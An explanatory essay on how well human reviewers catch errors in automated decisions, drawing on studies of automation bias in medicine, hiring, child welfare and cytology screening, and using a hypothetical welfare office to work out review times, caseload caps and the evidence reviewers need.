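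The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. They put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The 76.1% is an average over three cases with errors and three without. If the doctors in the second group did as well as their colleagues on the unaltered cases, they got about 62% of the altered ones right. That figure estimates how often they reached the right diagnosis, and it may overstate how well they checked the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* says that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may have avoided the errors by never looking at them.

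Every doctor in the trial could use ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. Studies that also measured people without AI suggest that bad advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level. Jabbour and colleagues found that a systematically biased model also lowered clinicians' accuracy below its unaided level, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

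Reviewers may feel no less confident when a system's error misleads them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with whether the system was right. An office that asked reviewers to send a specialist only the cases they were unsure about could therefore miss many of the errors.

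The best-known earlier experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

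When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them had the image in front of them, the kind of evidence the Cigna doctors allegedly lacked. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

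Researchers have found similar effects in other specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' results overall but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. A hospital that looked only at the average would see the improvement but not those errors.

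A general warning may not be enough because it does not identify which output is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received a warning about errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who received no warning. Yet participants who accepted more of the biased advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its reliability on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere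 from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The researchers produced the traffic-light ratings by averaging the ratings of three other language models, so the warnings would not help with an error that all the models shared. Such ratings would also seem to break Colorado's rule that AI may not assist in a requested review.

### Recruiters and lenders who set the advice aside

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring a system that is right. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found this in an experiment on discrimination, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make twelve choices each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or decided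 how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

Some professionals chose without seeing a model's grades. Others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

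The warning made no visible difference, as the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. But they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the grades. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) summarized that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

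The generic model still changed who was chosen. Professionals favoured women when they chose without advice, showed no preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. A slight influence in one direction was enough to change the overall result, even though people often rejected the advice. A single choice of a man over a woman need not look like an error, so checking cases one at a time is a poor way to find discrimination. Whoever supervises the system as a whole should compare how men and women fare across many cases.

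Gaudeul and colleagues also discuss *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it supports what one already believes. They cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on public sector decisions, and Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who reported that frontline officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This could matter a lot in a welfare office, where a reviewer who suspects that most claimants are cheating would be least likely to question the system when it wrongly flags someone.

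The new experiment offers only weak support for the idea. The professionals agreed with the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own, but this would happen even if they gave every recommendation the same weight, because they would have chosen many of the same applicants without it. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with none.

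### The call screeners in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that reviewers *can* catch errors comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Workers there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has scored most cases from 1 to 20 based on how likely the county is to later remove a child from home or receive another report. When the score for removal is 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

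Some of these scores were wrong because the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of details of a family's history. The county disclosed the fault, which let researchers study how workers responded to errors that nobody had planted. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their decisions fitted the corrected score better than the one on their screens.

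Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) later reached a similar conclusion with a more robust analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In most cases the workers overrode the tool appropriately, though they showed a slight automation bias where they needed approval. They did especially well when a score was too low, going ahead with investigations that the tool gave them little reason to open. The racial and socioeconomic disparities in their decisions were also substantially smaller than those the tool would have produced alone. This is an exception to Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms.

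The workers had several advantages over the people in the experiments. They had heard the call or read what the caller had said, information the tool had not used. They could also look up the family's records, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) points out that this let them see the correct child welfare history when the tool had miscalculated it. If the tool had treated a family as having no history and the records showed three earlier investigations, the worker had a factual reason to question the score. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had only their own reading of an ambiguous image, which is easier to doubt than a written record.

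The county also did not expect its workers to agree with every score. The tool estimated one kind of risk, while the decision also depended on things like the content of the call and whether the family had recently been investigated. Workers could disagree with a score without proving it wrong.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the tool's scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool existed. Seniority might not be the cause, since the two groups could differ in other ways. If it is, an agency's reviewers could catch fewer errors as senior staff leave, even if the written procedure stays the same.

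The Allegheny result has an important limit. The researchers counted a score as wrong when it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, and many of the differences were small. They did not test whether workers could tell when the model had the right data but still misjudged a family. The woman with the back pay has that kind of problem, so a reviewer who only checked the system's data against her wage record would find nothing wrong.

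### From experiments to daily work

The catch rate in an experiment is a poor estimate of the catch rate in an office, and it could be too high or too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Experiments can overstate how often reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes a case, more than three times what the welfare reviewers have, and they knew they were taking part in a study. Errors were also common, making up half of the altered set of recommendations and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions were meant to build trust, while a welfare reviewer who handles 2,000 flags in the first month would see about 1,800 correct ones.

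In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which participants relied more on AI over time if it gave them direct answers. He reports that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so it is hard to say how fast the effect would build up in an office.

Experiments can also make reviewers look worse than they are. In a study, a doctor given a written case cannot examine the patient, and a radiologist usually cannot ask a colleague. In practice, a welfare reviewer could phone a claimant to ask about her wages. Researchers may also choose more convincing errors than the system would make.

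Some field studies have found little sign of people copying a system's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had used it, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because a doctor who ignores the chatbot avoids its mistakes without noticing them.

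Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, also appear to have kept to their own judgement. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied verbatim transcripts of the workers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they rarely changed their decision to match it, and tended to explain it away by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked the context. These can be good reasons, but a worker who gives them whenever a score conflicts with their view will reject correct scores along with wrong ones.

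Judges also depart from algorithms fairly often. *Man and machine* reports a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a pretrial release tool, 70% of the time. We can't tell from this whether the other 30% were good overrides, partly because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The review also mentions a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm, while Green found that judges' departures typically made decisions worse. An office's average catch rate could similarly combine one reviewer who finds most errors with another who finds almost none.

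The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement between studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle find out the answer. When people predict someone's future behaviour, as the recruiters and lenders did, researchers have mostly found the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. A welfare flag is closer to a diagnosis, because the woman either is or isn't entitled to this month's payment, so the office should probably worry more about reviewers who accept wrong flags than about reviewers who cancel correct ones.

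The office would not learn from its ordinary work which problem it had. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on how well they or the AI performed, and the welfare reviewers would get very little. If 5% of the 600 people they wrongly suspended each month appealed, the office would hear about 30 of its reviewers' mistakes. It would probably hear nothing from the 540 people it was still paying by mistake.

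## How much time does a review need?

Laws on automated decisions often set a deadline for a review but rarely specify how much work should go into it. A company can meet Colorado's 45-day deadline by leaving a request untouched for 44 days and looking at it briefly on the last day. Deadlines matter to people waiting for their income, but an office with too few reviewers can meet them only by spending less time on each case. Colorado's rules come closest to a standard of effort with the phrase "the time reasonably necessary", but an employer can't work out from the phrase how much time that is.

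The welfare office's 3.6 minutes a case doesn't show how much time a review needs either. It is 720 hours divided by 12,000 flags, so it reflects the office's budget rather than the difficulty of the cases. If the system flagged twice as many people next month, reviewers would have only 1.8 minutes for each, even though the cases would be just as difficult.

### What reviewers do when they hurry

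In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra seconds help people reject bad advice. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as past failures and hours of study. After 15 practice cases, each participant judged 36 students with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had told participants the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only 58% of these cases. In eight of them, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, creating an error that participants should have learned enough to question.

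Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. The fitted trend is a rise of about 15 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be from 1.5 to 27. On the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, even though a quarter of those predictions were also wrong. More time seems to have helped only with errors that people knew enough to recognise, and an extra ten minutes would do little for a welfare reviewer who can't see the payslip.

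*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested gentler time pressure. For 20 minutes, 316 participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by matching symptoms to written rules. Some saw a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red when it ran out, but they could keep working without penalty. An AI gave the best answer 60% of the time, a second-best answer 20% and a wrong one 20%.

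| | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Accepted wrong or second-best advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% |
| No advice | 86 → 44 | n/a | 66% → 51% |

The people who saw the advice first averaged 41 seconds, well under the timer's recommended 60. They also accepted far more bad advice, but their accuracy fell by only three points, partly because a second-best answer earned half marks. A manager who looked only at the averages would have seen the work take about half the time with almost no loss of accuracy.

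In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with a timer kept much the same pace after it was switched off. An office that has rushed its reviewers for years may therefore learn little about how much time a review needs by removing the time pressure for a week and timing them.

Hurrying does not always make people follow the system. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. Those with less time to revise their answers usually relied on the advice less. A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry do whatever takes the least effort. In that experiment, the easiest option was to keep their first answer, whereas for a welfare reviewer it is to accept the flag.

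These were short online tasks for volunteers, but a study of cervical screening found something similar among trained staff. Cytotechnologists examine smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. At a laboratory in Indianapolis, an imaging system picked out 22 areas of each slide. The screener could pass the slide if these looked normal, but otherwise had to examine all of it. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three screeners through 9,667 slides. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, each had a target about 15% above that faster pace.

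Between the first phase and the last, the average time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes, almost exactly the time the welfare reviewers have for a case. The share of slides that the screeners examined in full fell from 25.2% to 20.1%, and the share in which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. (The paper's counts for the individual screeners put the last figure at 8.6%.) Colleagues rescreened every slide and found that the false-negative rate had risen from 3.8% to 7.0%, but the screeners missed only 32 abnormal slides in all, so the rise could be due to chance.

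The researchers had told the screeners that the target was not a quota, but the screeners treated it as one, and two of them used timers to keep pace. They stopped discussing difficult slides with colleagues because it took too long, and said afterwards that they had thought less about the patients. The fastest screener's detection rate had already dropped from 11.7% to 8.2% in the second phase, when the only instruction was to go as fast as felt safe. The study covered three people at one laboratory and had no comparison group, so it can't establish a general rule, but it is a reason not to rely on reviewers to notice when they are working too fast.

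### Working out the time for a welfare review

An office can find out how long a review takes by measuring the work itself:

1. Sort the flags into types according to what a reviewer has to read, and draw a random sample of each.
2. Have experienced staff decide these cases without seeing the system's output and without a timer or target. Record how long they take, and have other staff check the answers.
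3. Add the time needed to compare the decision with the output and to write down the reasons.
4. Multiply the result for each type by the number of flags, then set the number of staff or the number of flags to match.

The staff should decide the sample cases without seeing the system's output, because people who see it may simply accept it, and the office would then be measuring how long that takes. The second step also shows whether review can work at all. Ben Green, who surveyed the 41 oversight policies, points out that people are often poor at making statistical predictions. He asks, as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, why they would be good at evaluating a machine's. If experienced staff with unlimited time still get the sample cases wrong, more time won't help, and the office needs better evidence or different reviewers.

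Suppose the welfare office does this and gets the following results, in minutes.

| Type of flag | Share of flags | Deciding unaided | Checking the output and recording reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employer, complete records | 60% | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Back pay or two jobs | 30% | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Missing or conflicting records | 10% | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| Average | | 14.4 | 3.6 | 18 |

Reviewers now have 3.6 minutes per flag, which would cover the checking and the note but leave no time to decide the case. Reviewing 12,000 flags a month at 18 minutes each would take 3,600 hours. The office would need 30 reviewers instead of six, and the extra 24 would cost about $104,000 a month at $36 an hour. With its current 720 hours, the office could properly review 2,400 flags a month.

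(The earlier figure of 28 minutes answered a different question, namely how much checking would pay for itself if every missed error cost the office $1,000. On that formula, an 18-minute review catches about 83% of the wrong flags, and roughly 200 people a month still lose money they are entitled to.)

To reduce the number of flags to 2,400, the office might flag only larger discrepancies between wages and payments, or fix the rule that misreads back pay. It could not approve the other 9,600 unread. It would also have to measure review times again, because the remaining cases may be harder. If the simple flags disappeared and the other two types stayed in the same proportion to each other, the average review would take 31.5 minutes, and the six reviewers could handle only about 1,370 flags.

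Reviewers can also become less careful after the measurement. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on research literature and interviews with 14 experts to study how people might lose control of AI systems. It found that operators review the outputs of software agents less critically as the agents prove useful. The study did not measure how quickly this happens, but the finding is a reason to repeat the measurement at intervals, because reviewers may no longer take the time they once needed.

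### Why the average isn't enough

None of the three types of case takes the average of 18 minutes. Most flags take 9 minutes, the woman with the back pay needs 24, and people with missing records need 54. Caseloads also differ between reviewers. At 18 minutes a case, a manager might expect everyone to clear 400 flags in 120 hours, but a reviewer who happened to get twice the usual share of missing records, and fewer simple cases, would need 150. That reviewer would have to rush, and could save time most easily on the longest files.

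An office with exactly enough staff for an average month will also fall behind. If 13,200 flags arrive instead of 12,000, the 30 reviewers must leave 1,200 unread or cut the average review to 16.4 minutes. A quiet month makes up for this only if there is a backlog to work through, because reviewers can't save unused hours for later.

Queueing theory shows how quickly delays build up. If cases reach a single reviewer at random, the average wait before the reviewer starts on one is:

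*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) · *m*₂/(2*m*)

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, *m* is the average time per case and *m*₂ is the average of the squared times. For the welfare flags, *m* is 18 and *m*₂ is 513. The wait is 57 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, just over two hours at 90%, and four and a half hours at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Thirty reviewers sharing one queue would have much shorter waits, because each case goes to whoever is free first, but their queue would also keep growing if they had no spare time.

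A growing backlog puts pressure on reviewers even if nobody sets a target. If the office planned for its staff to be busy 85% of the time, it would need 36 reviewers. The six extra salaries may look wasteful in a quiet week, but without them reviewers would read each flag less carefully when more flags came in.

### The limit of 100 slides a day

American law caps the caseload of cervical screeners. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, summarised the federal rule (42 CFR 493.1274) for a government advisory committee. The laboratory's technical supervisor sets a limit for each screener based on that person's performance and reassesses it every six months. No limit may exceed 100 slides in an eight-hour day, or 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may do up to 50. The laboratory must record the number of slides examined and the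 hours spent examining them.

Automated screening complicated the rule because laboratories that use it must follow the manufacturer's instructions. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep imaging system with a limit of 200 slides a day. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that this limit relied on a trial with only eight screeners. The highest daily rate in the trial, 320 slides, came from multiplying one screener's fastest hourly rate by eight hours. The screener with the highest average, 230 slides a day, had screened for only about 4.5 hours a day. No screener had shown they could keep up either rate for a full day. A second system, approved in 2008, had a limit of 170 slides a day.

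In 2010, after inspectors found that laboratories were miscalculating workloads, the FDA and the agency that enforces the rule adopted a common method for calculating them. A slide counts as 0.5 if the screener looks only at the areas the machine picked out, and as 1 if the screener examines the whole slide by hand. If the screener does both, it counts as 1.5, because the full examination adds a whole slide to the count, a pathologist explains in CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A screener's total may not exceed 100.

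This counting method is a good idea because it counts the extra work of following up something suspicious. But the limit still seems too high. In the last phase of the Indianapolis study, the three screeners averaged 118.5 slides a day and examined 20.1% of them in full, which counts as 83 slides under the 2010 method. The limit for their 6.7-hour day would have been 84, so they could have complied with the law while working at the speed that led them to find fewer abnormalities.

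In 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a maximum count of 70. The screeners' usual pace comes to 66 on the same count, so this lower limit would have allowed it but not the faster pace. The recommendation assumed that screeners would examine at least 15% to 20% of slides in full. At 20%, a count of 70 means 100 actual slides. The task force explained in CAP Today that the maximum applied to a laboratory's average, not to each individual, because speed varies with the slide, the hour and the screener. In the same magazine, Elsheikh described a review by Renshaw and colleagues of earlier studies, which found that the imaging system helped screeners find more high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not above that.

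Laboratories also need to know which hours count. Roberson (2012) argued in a public comment that the federal rule predates automated screening and that regulators should account for time spent on data entry and rest breaks. New York does this by counting only hours spent examining slides, under the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). A screener's work at other laboratories counts towards the same limit. The state allows up to 80 cervical slides a day, an average of six minutes each, though a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for a screener with a good record. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the maximum to 100 for everyone and ending that exception. Senior staff would still re-examine 10% of the slides that screeners had passed as negative.

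Laboratories that use newer AI systems still need local workload limits. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) gives instructions for a system that selects images of suspicious cells and displays them in a gallery. The images are in no order of importance, so the screener must look at all of them. In Hologic's trial of 1,994 slides, screening with the system detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers, compared with 74.0% for an ordinary microscope, with slightly more false alarms. The results differed between laboratories. For low-grade abnormalities or worse, detection rose from 72.6% to 89.7% at one laboratory and fell from 93.1% to 85.9% at another. Hologic tells each laboratory to set individual workload limits, which seems right, although a company that markets faster screening is not the ideal source of such instructions.

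The welfare office could adapt the counting method to its own flags. A nine-minute flag would count as 0.5, a 24-minute flag as 1.33 and a 54-minute flag as 3. Each reviewer's total could not exceed 400 a month. A reviewer with an unusually difficult batch would reach the maximum after fewer cases and would have no reason to rush.

### Quotas for Social Security judges

The slide rule limits how much work a person may do. In October 2007, the US Social Security Administration instead set a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year for each of its administrative law judges, who hear appeals of decisions on disability claims. At the time, 56% of the judges were deciding fewer than 500, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*. Over about 1,900 working hours a year, the goal leaves 2.7 to 3.8 hours for each case, at least 45 times what the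 welfare reviewers have. But a hearing can involve a long medical file and live testimony.

The agency set the goal to reduce a backlog, which matters because people may have no income while they wait for a hearing. The judges' union sued, claiming that the goal was an illegal quota because the agency enforced it through discipline. Randall Frye, the union's president, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "the easy way out is to pay the case", because a decision to pay might be only three pages long. The union claimed in the lawsuit that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have refused. Pressure would then favour the claimant, unlike in the welfare office, where it favours suspension. The union had an interest in lower targets, so its account is not neutral, but it is consistent with the idea that hurried people choose whatever takes the least work.

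The union lost because the trial court held that it had no jurisdiction, and the appeals court affirmed in 2015. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the judges' legal remedy for interference with their independence did not cover the "incidental consequences of a bona fide production quota". The Wisconsin Law Journal (2015) reported that he thought a 15-minute limit on hearings would be different, because it would dangerously reduce the quality of justice. The court did not decide whether 500 to 700 cases a year left enough time for each. Welfare clerks, who lack the judges' statutory independence, would probably find it even harder to challenge a quota.

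*Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, later examined where the number came from. The Social Security Administration reported that it had used trend data and input from some regional managers, but it had not documented the process. GAO also noted that the agency had kept the same figure since 2007 even though case files had grown. Trend data show how fast judges have been working, not how long a sound decision takes. If judges were already rushing in 2007, the agency would have built the rushing into its goal.

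Since 2017, the agency had also required judges to schedule at least 50 hearings a month, according to Government Executive's *Biden Admin. Suspends Immigration Judge Quotas, Prompting Similar Requests Elsewhere* (2021). Melissa McIntosh, by then the union's president, said that judges who fell short had to make up the difference in other months and could face discipline. When the government suspended quotas for immigration judges in 2021, her union asked for its judges' quotas to be suspended too.

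### Minimum times, caseload caps and speed targets

A legal minimum time for each review would be the simplest way to stop reviews as short as Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds, but reviewers can satisfy it by leaving a file open while they do something else. Rastogi and colleagues kept their participants on each case until the time ran out, and only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all of it. A minimum also wastes time on easy cases. If every welfare review had to last 18 minutes, reviewers would spend 1,080 hours a month waiting on the 7,200 simple flags, more than the office's six reviewers work in total. A much lower minimum, such as the two minutes it might take to open and read a payslip, would waste little time but would catch only the worst reviews. It would be more useful as an alarm that prompts a supervisor to look at a batch than as proof that anyone read the cases.

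A cap on caseload lets reviewers move time from easy cases to hard ones, and they gain less by rushing because they can't be assigned more than the maximum. They can still hurry to finish early. In the last phase, the Indianapolis screeners ran out of slides before their shifts ended, so a cap should apply to each hour of actual review as well as to the day. The cap also has to be based on a measurement of careful work. Laboratories could cite the 200-slide limit as an official number, but it was about twice the workload at which the imaging system had stopped helping.

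There is good evidence against individual speed targets. Even a timer with no penalty made the puzzle-solvers accept more bad advice, and the screeners turned an "expectation" into a quota on their own. A ban would therefore have to cover informal targets and rankings, such as Cigna's monthly scorecard. Managers would still need to count cases to plan staffing, and to notice if one reviewer takes three times as long as colleagues on similar files, but they can do both without rewarding anyone for speed.

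A weighted cap based on measured times, combined with a ban on speed targets, seems the best of these options for the welfare office. It would work only if the office decided what happens to flags above the cap. With six reviewers and 12,000 flags, about 9,600 would go unread each month. If payments to the people in those unread cases stopped automatically, the cap would protect reviewers but harm claimants. If the payments continued until somebody had read the file, the office would bear the cost of the delay, which would give it a reason to hire more reviewers or flag fewer people.

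## What must the reviewer be shown?

A reviewer with 24 minutes for a back-pay case can't use the time well if the screen shows only "earnings above limit". The table lists seven kinds of information that a review needs. Colorado's and California's definitions already cover several of them. The examples come from the case of the woman with the back pay, though some figures are invented. Her wage record shows $2,600 for the month, of which $1,700 was back pay, and the limit is $1,500.

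| Information | Errors it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary evidence | A false or incomplete record, or a true one that the system misread | Her payslip lists $1,700 as back pay |
| The person's own account | Facts missing from every file | She explains that her employer paid her late |
| The output and its principal factors | A wrong fact or a wrong step behind the output | The system counted all $2,600 as last month's earnings |
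| The output's uncertainty | A close call that looks like a clear one | The name on the wage record matches hers, but the address doesn't |
| The system's purpose and known limits | Use on cases the system can't handle | The wage data give the date of payment, not the dates of the work |
| The error rate on similar cases | A recurring fault that one file can't reveal | Staff checked 100 flags involving back pay or two jobs and found 15 wrong |
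| The rule the decision must satisfy | A true fact that doesn't justify the decision | Pay for work done before the claim doesn't count |

The factors have to be specific enough to check. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" and so has nothing to investigate. An applicant who is told that the record shows four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can question the record or how the employer applied the requirement. A reviewer needs the same detail, such as "$2,600 counted against a limit of $1,500" rather than "earnings data".

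A system's confidence scores and its error rate also reveal different mistakes. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow wrong advice. But a confidence score usually depends on the same data as the output, so a mistyped wage record can produce a wrong flag with high confidence. The office can find the true error rate only by having staff check a random sample of flags against the evidence.

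Giving reviewers a false error rate may be worse than giving them none. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Whenever reviewers looked up a line that exposed the error, they corrected it. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how people would behave, but an office should still date its error rates and replace old ones.

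### Why the system's own data are not enough

Suppose that 840 of the office's 1,200 wrong flags come from errors in the records, such as an employer reporting one worker's wages under another's number, and the other 360 come from the system misreading correct records. A reviewer who sees only the data the system used can't tell a false wage of $2,600 from a true one, so they can catch at most the 360 misreadings, or 30% of the wrong flags, however much time they have.

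The reviewer could cancel every flag that looks sound, but this would do more harm than good. The 840 are mixed in with 10,800 correct flags, so only about 7% of the flags that look sound are wrong. On the earlier figures, a wrongful suspension costs $1,000 and a wrongly continued payment $200. Confirming one of these flags therefore causes $72 of harm on average, and cancelling it causes $186. A careful reviewer with no other evidence would confirm them all, including the 840. (Some wrong records do give themselves away, like a weekly wage of $90,000 for a part-time cleaner. The example assumes that these don't.)

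Even 360 is optimistic, because it includes the woman with the back pay, whose payslip was never among the system's inputs. A reviewer who saw only those inputs would miss the error in her case, but would catch simpler misreadings, such as a payment that the system counted twice.

More general research on people working with AI has reached a similar conclusion. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues, who identified differences in information and in ability as two reasons why a person and a machine together might beat either alone. It also treats the correlation between their errors as a limit on what they can achieve together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring how much useful information one party has that the other's decisions do not use. Before hiring reviewers,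 a welfare office could ask what they will know that the software doesn't. In Allegheny County, that included the content of the call. If the reviewers will know nothing extra, they can add only their skill, which better software might replace.

### Corroboration from the same source

The same limit affects laws that require corroboration, such as California's SB 947 on discipline and dismissal. Unless such a law requires evidence from a separate source, a deployer could corroborate an output with a second copy of the data that produced it.

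In the welfare office, a reviewer might check the wage record against a tax file. If the tax authority compiled its file from the same payroll report, the two will agree even when the report is wrong, so the check will confirm all 840 false records. A bank statement comes from a different organisation. If bank statements agreed with false records 5% of the time, checking against them would confirm only 42 of the 840.

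People seem to give such agreement more weight than it deserves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. All of them saw an AI model's advice, based on a car's photographs and specifications together. Half also saw the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy.

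Participants who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). These differences came from cars on which the verdicts agreed; seeing the verdicts disagree made no detectable difference. Agreement may be more informative in ordinary use than the experiment's design allowed, but both verdicts came from one model, so both can contain the same mistake.

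A law or office policy could address this by requiring at least one piece of evidence that the system did not use and that doesn't come from the same original record as the evidence it did use. The reviewer would then need to know who first recorded each fact, so the screen should show the origin of every document.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

Designers often add an explanation to an output, hoping reviewers will notice bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether this works with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law school admission test questions. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person working alone, so that each could gain from the other.

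On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Accuracy was no higher, at 88%, when the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence for the book reviews or the law questions either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

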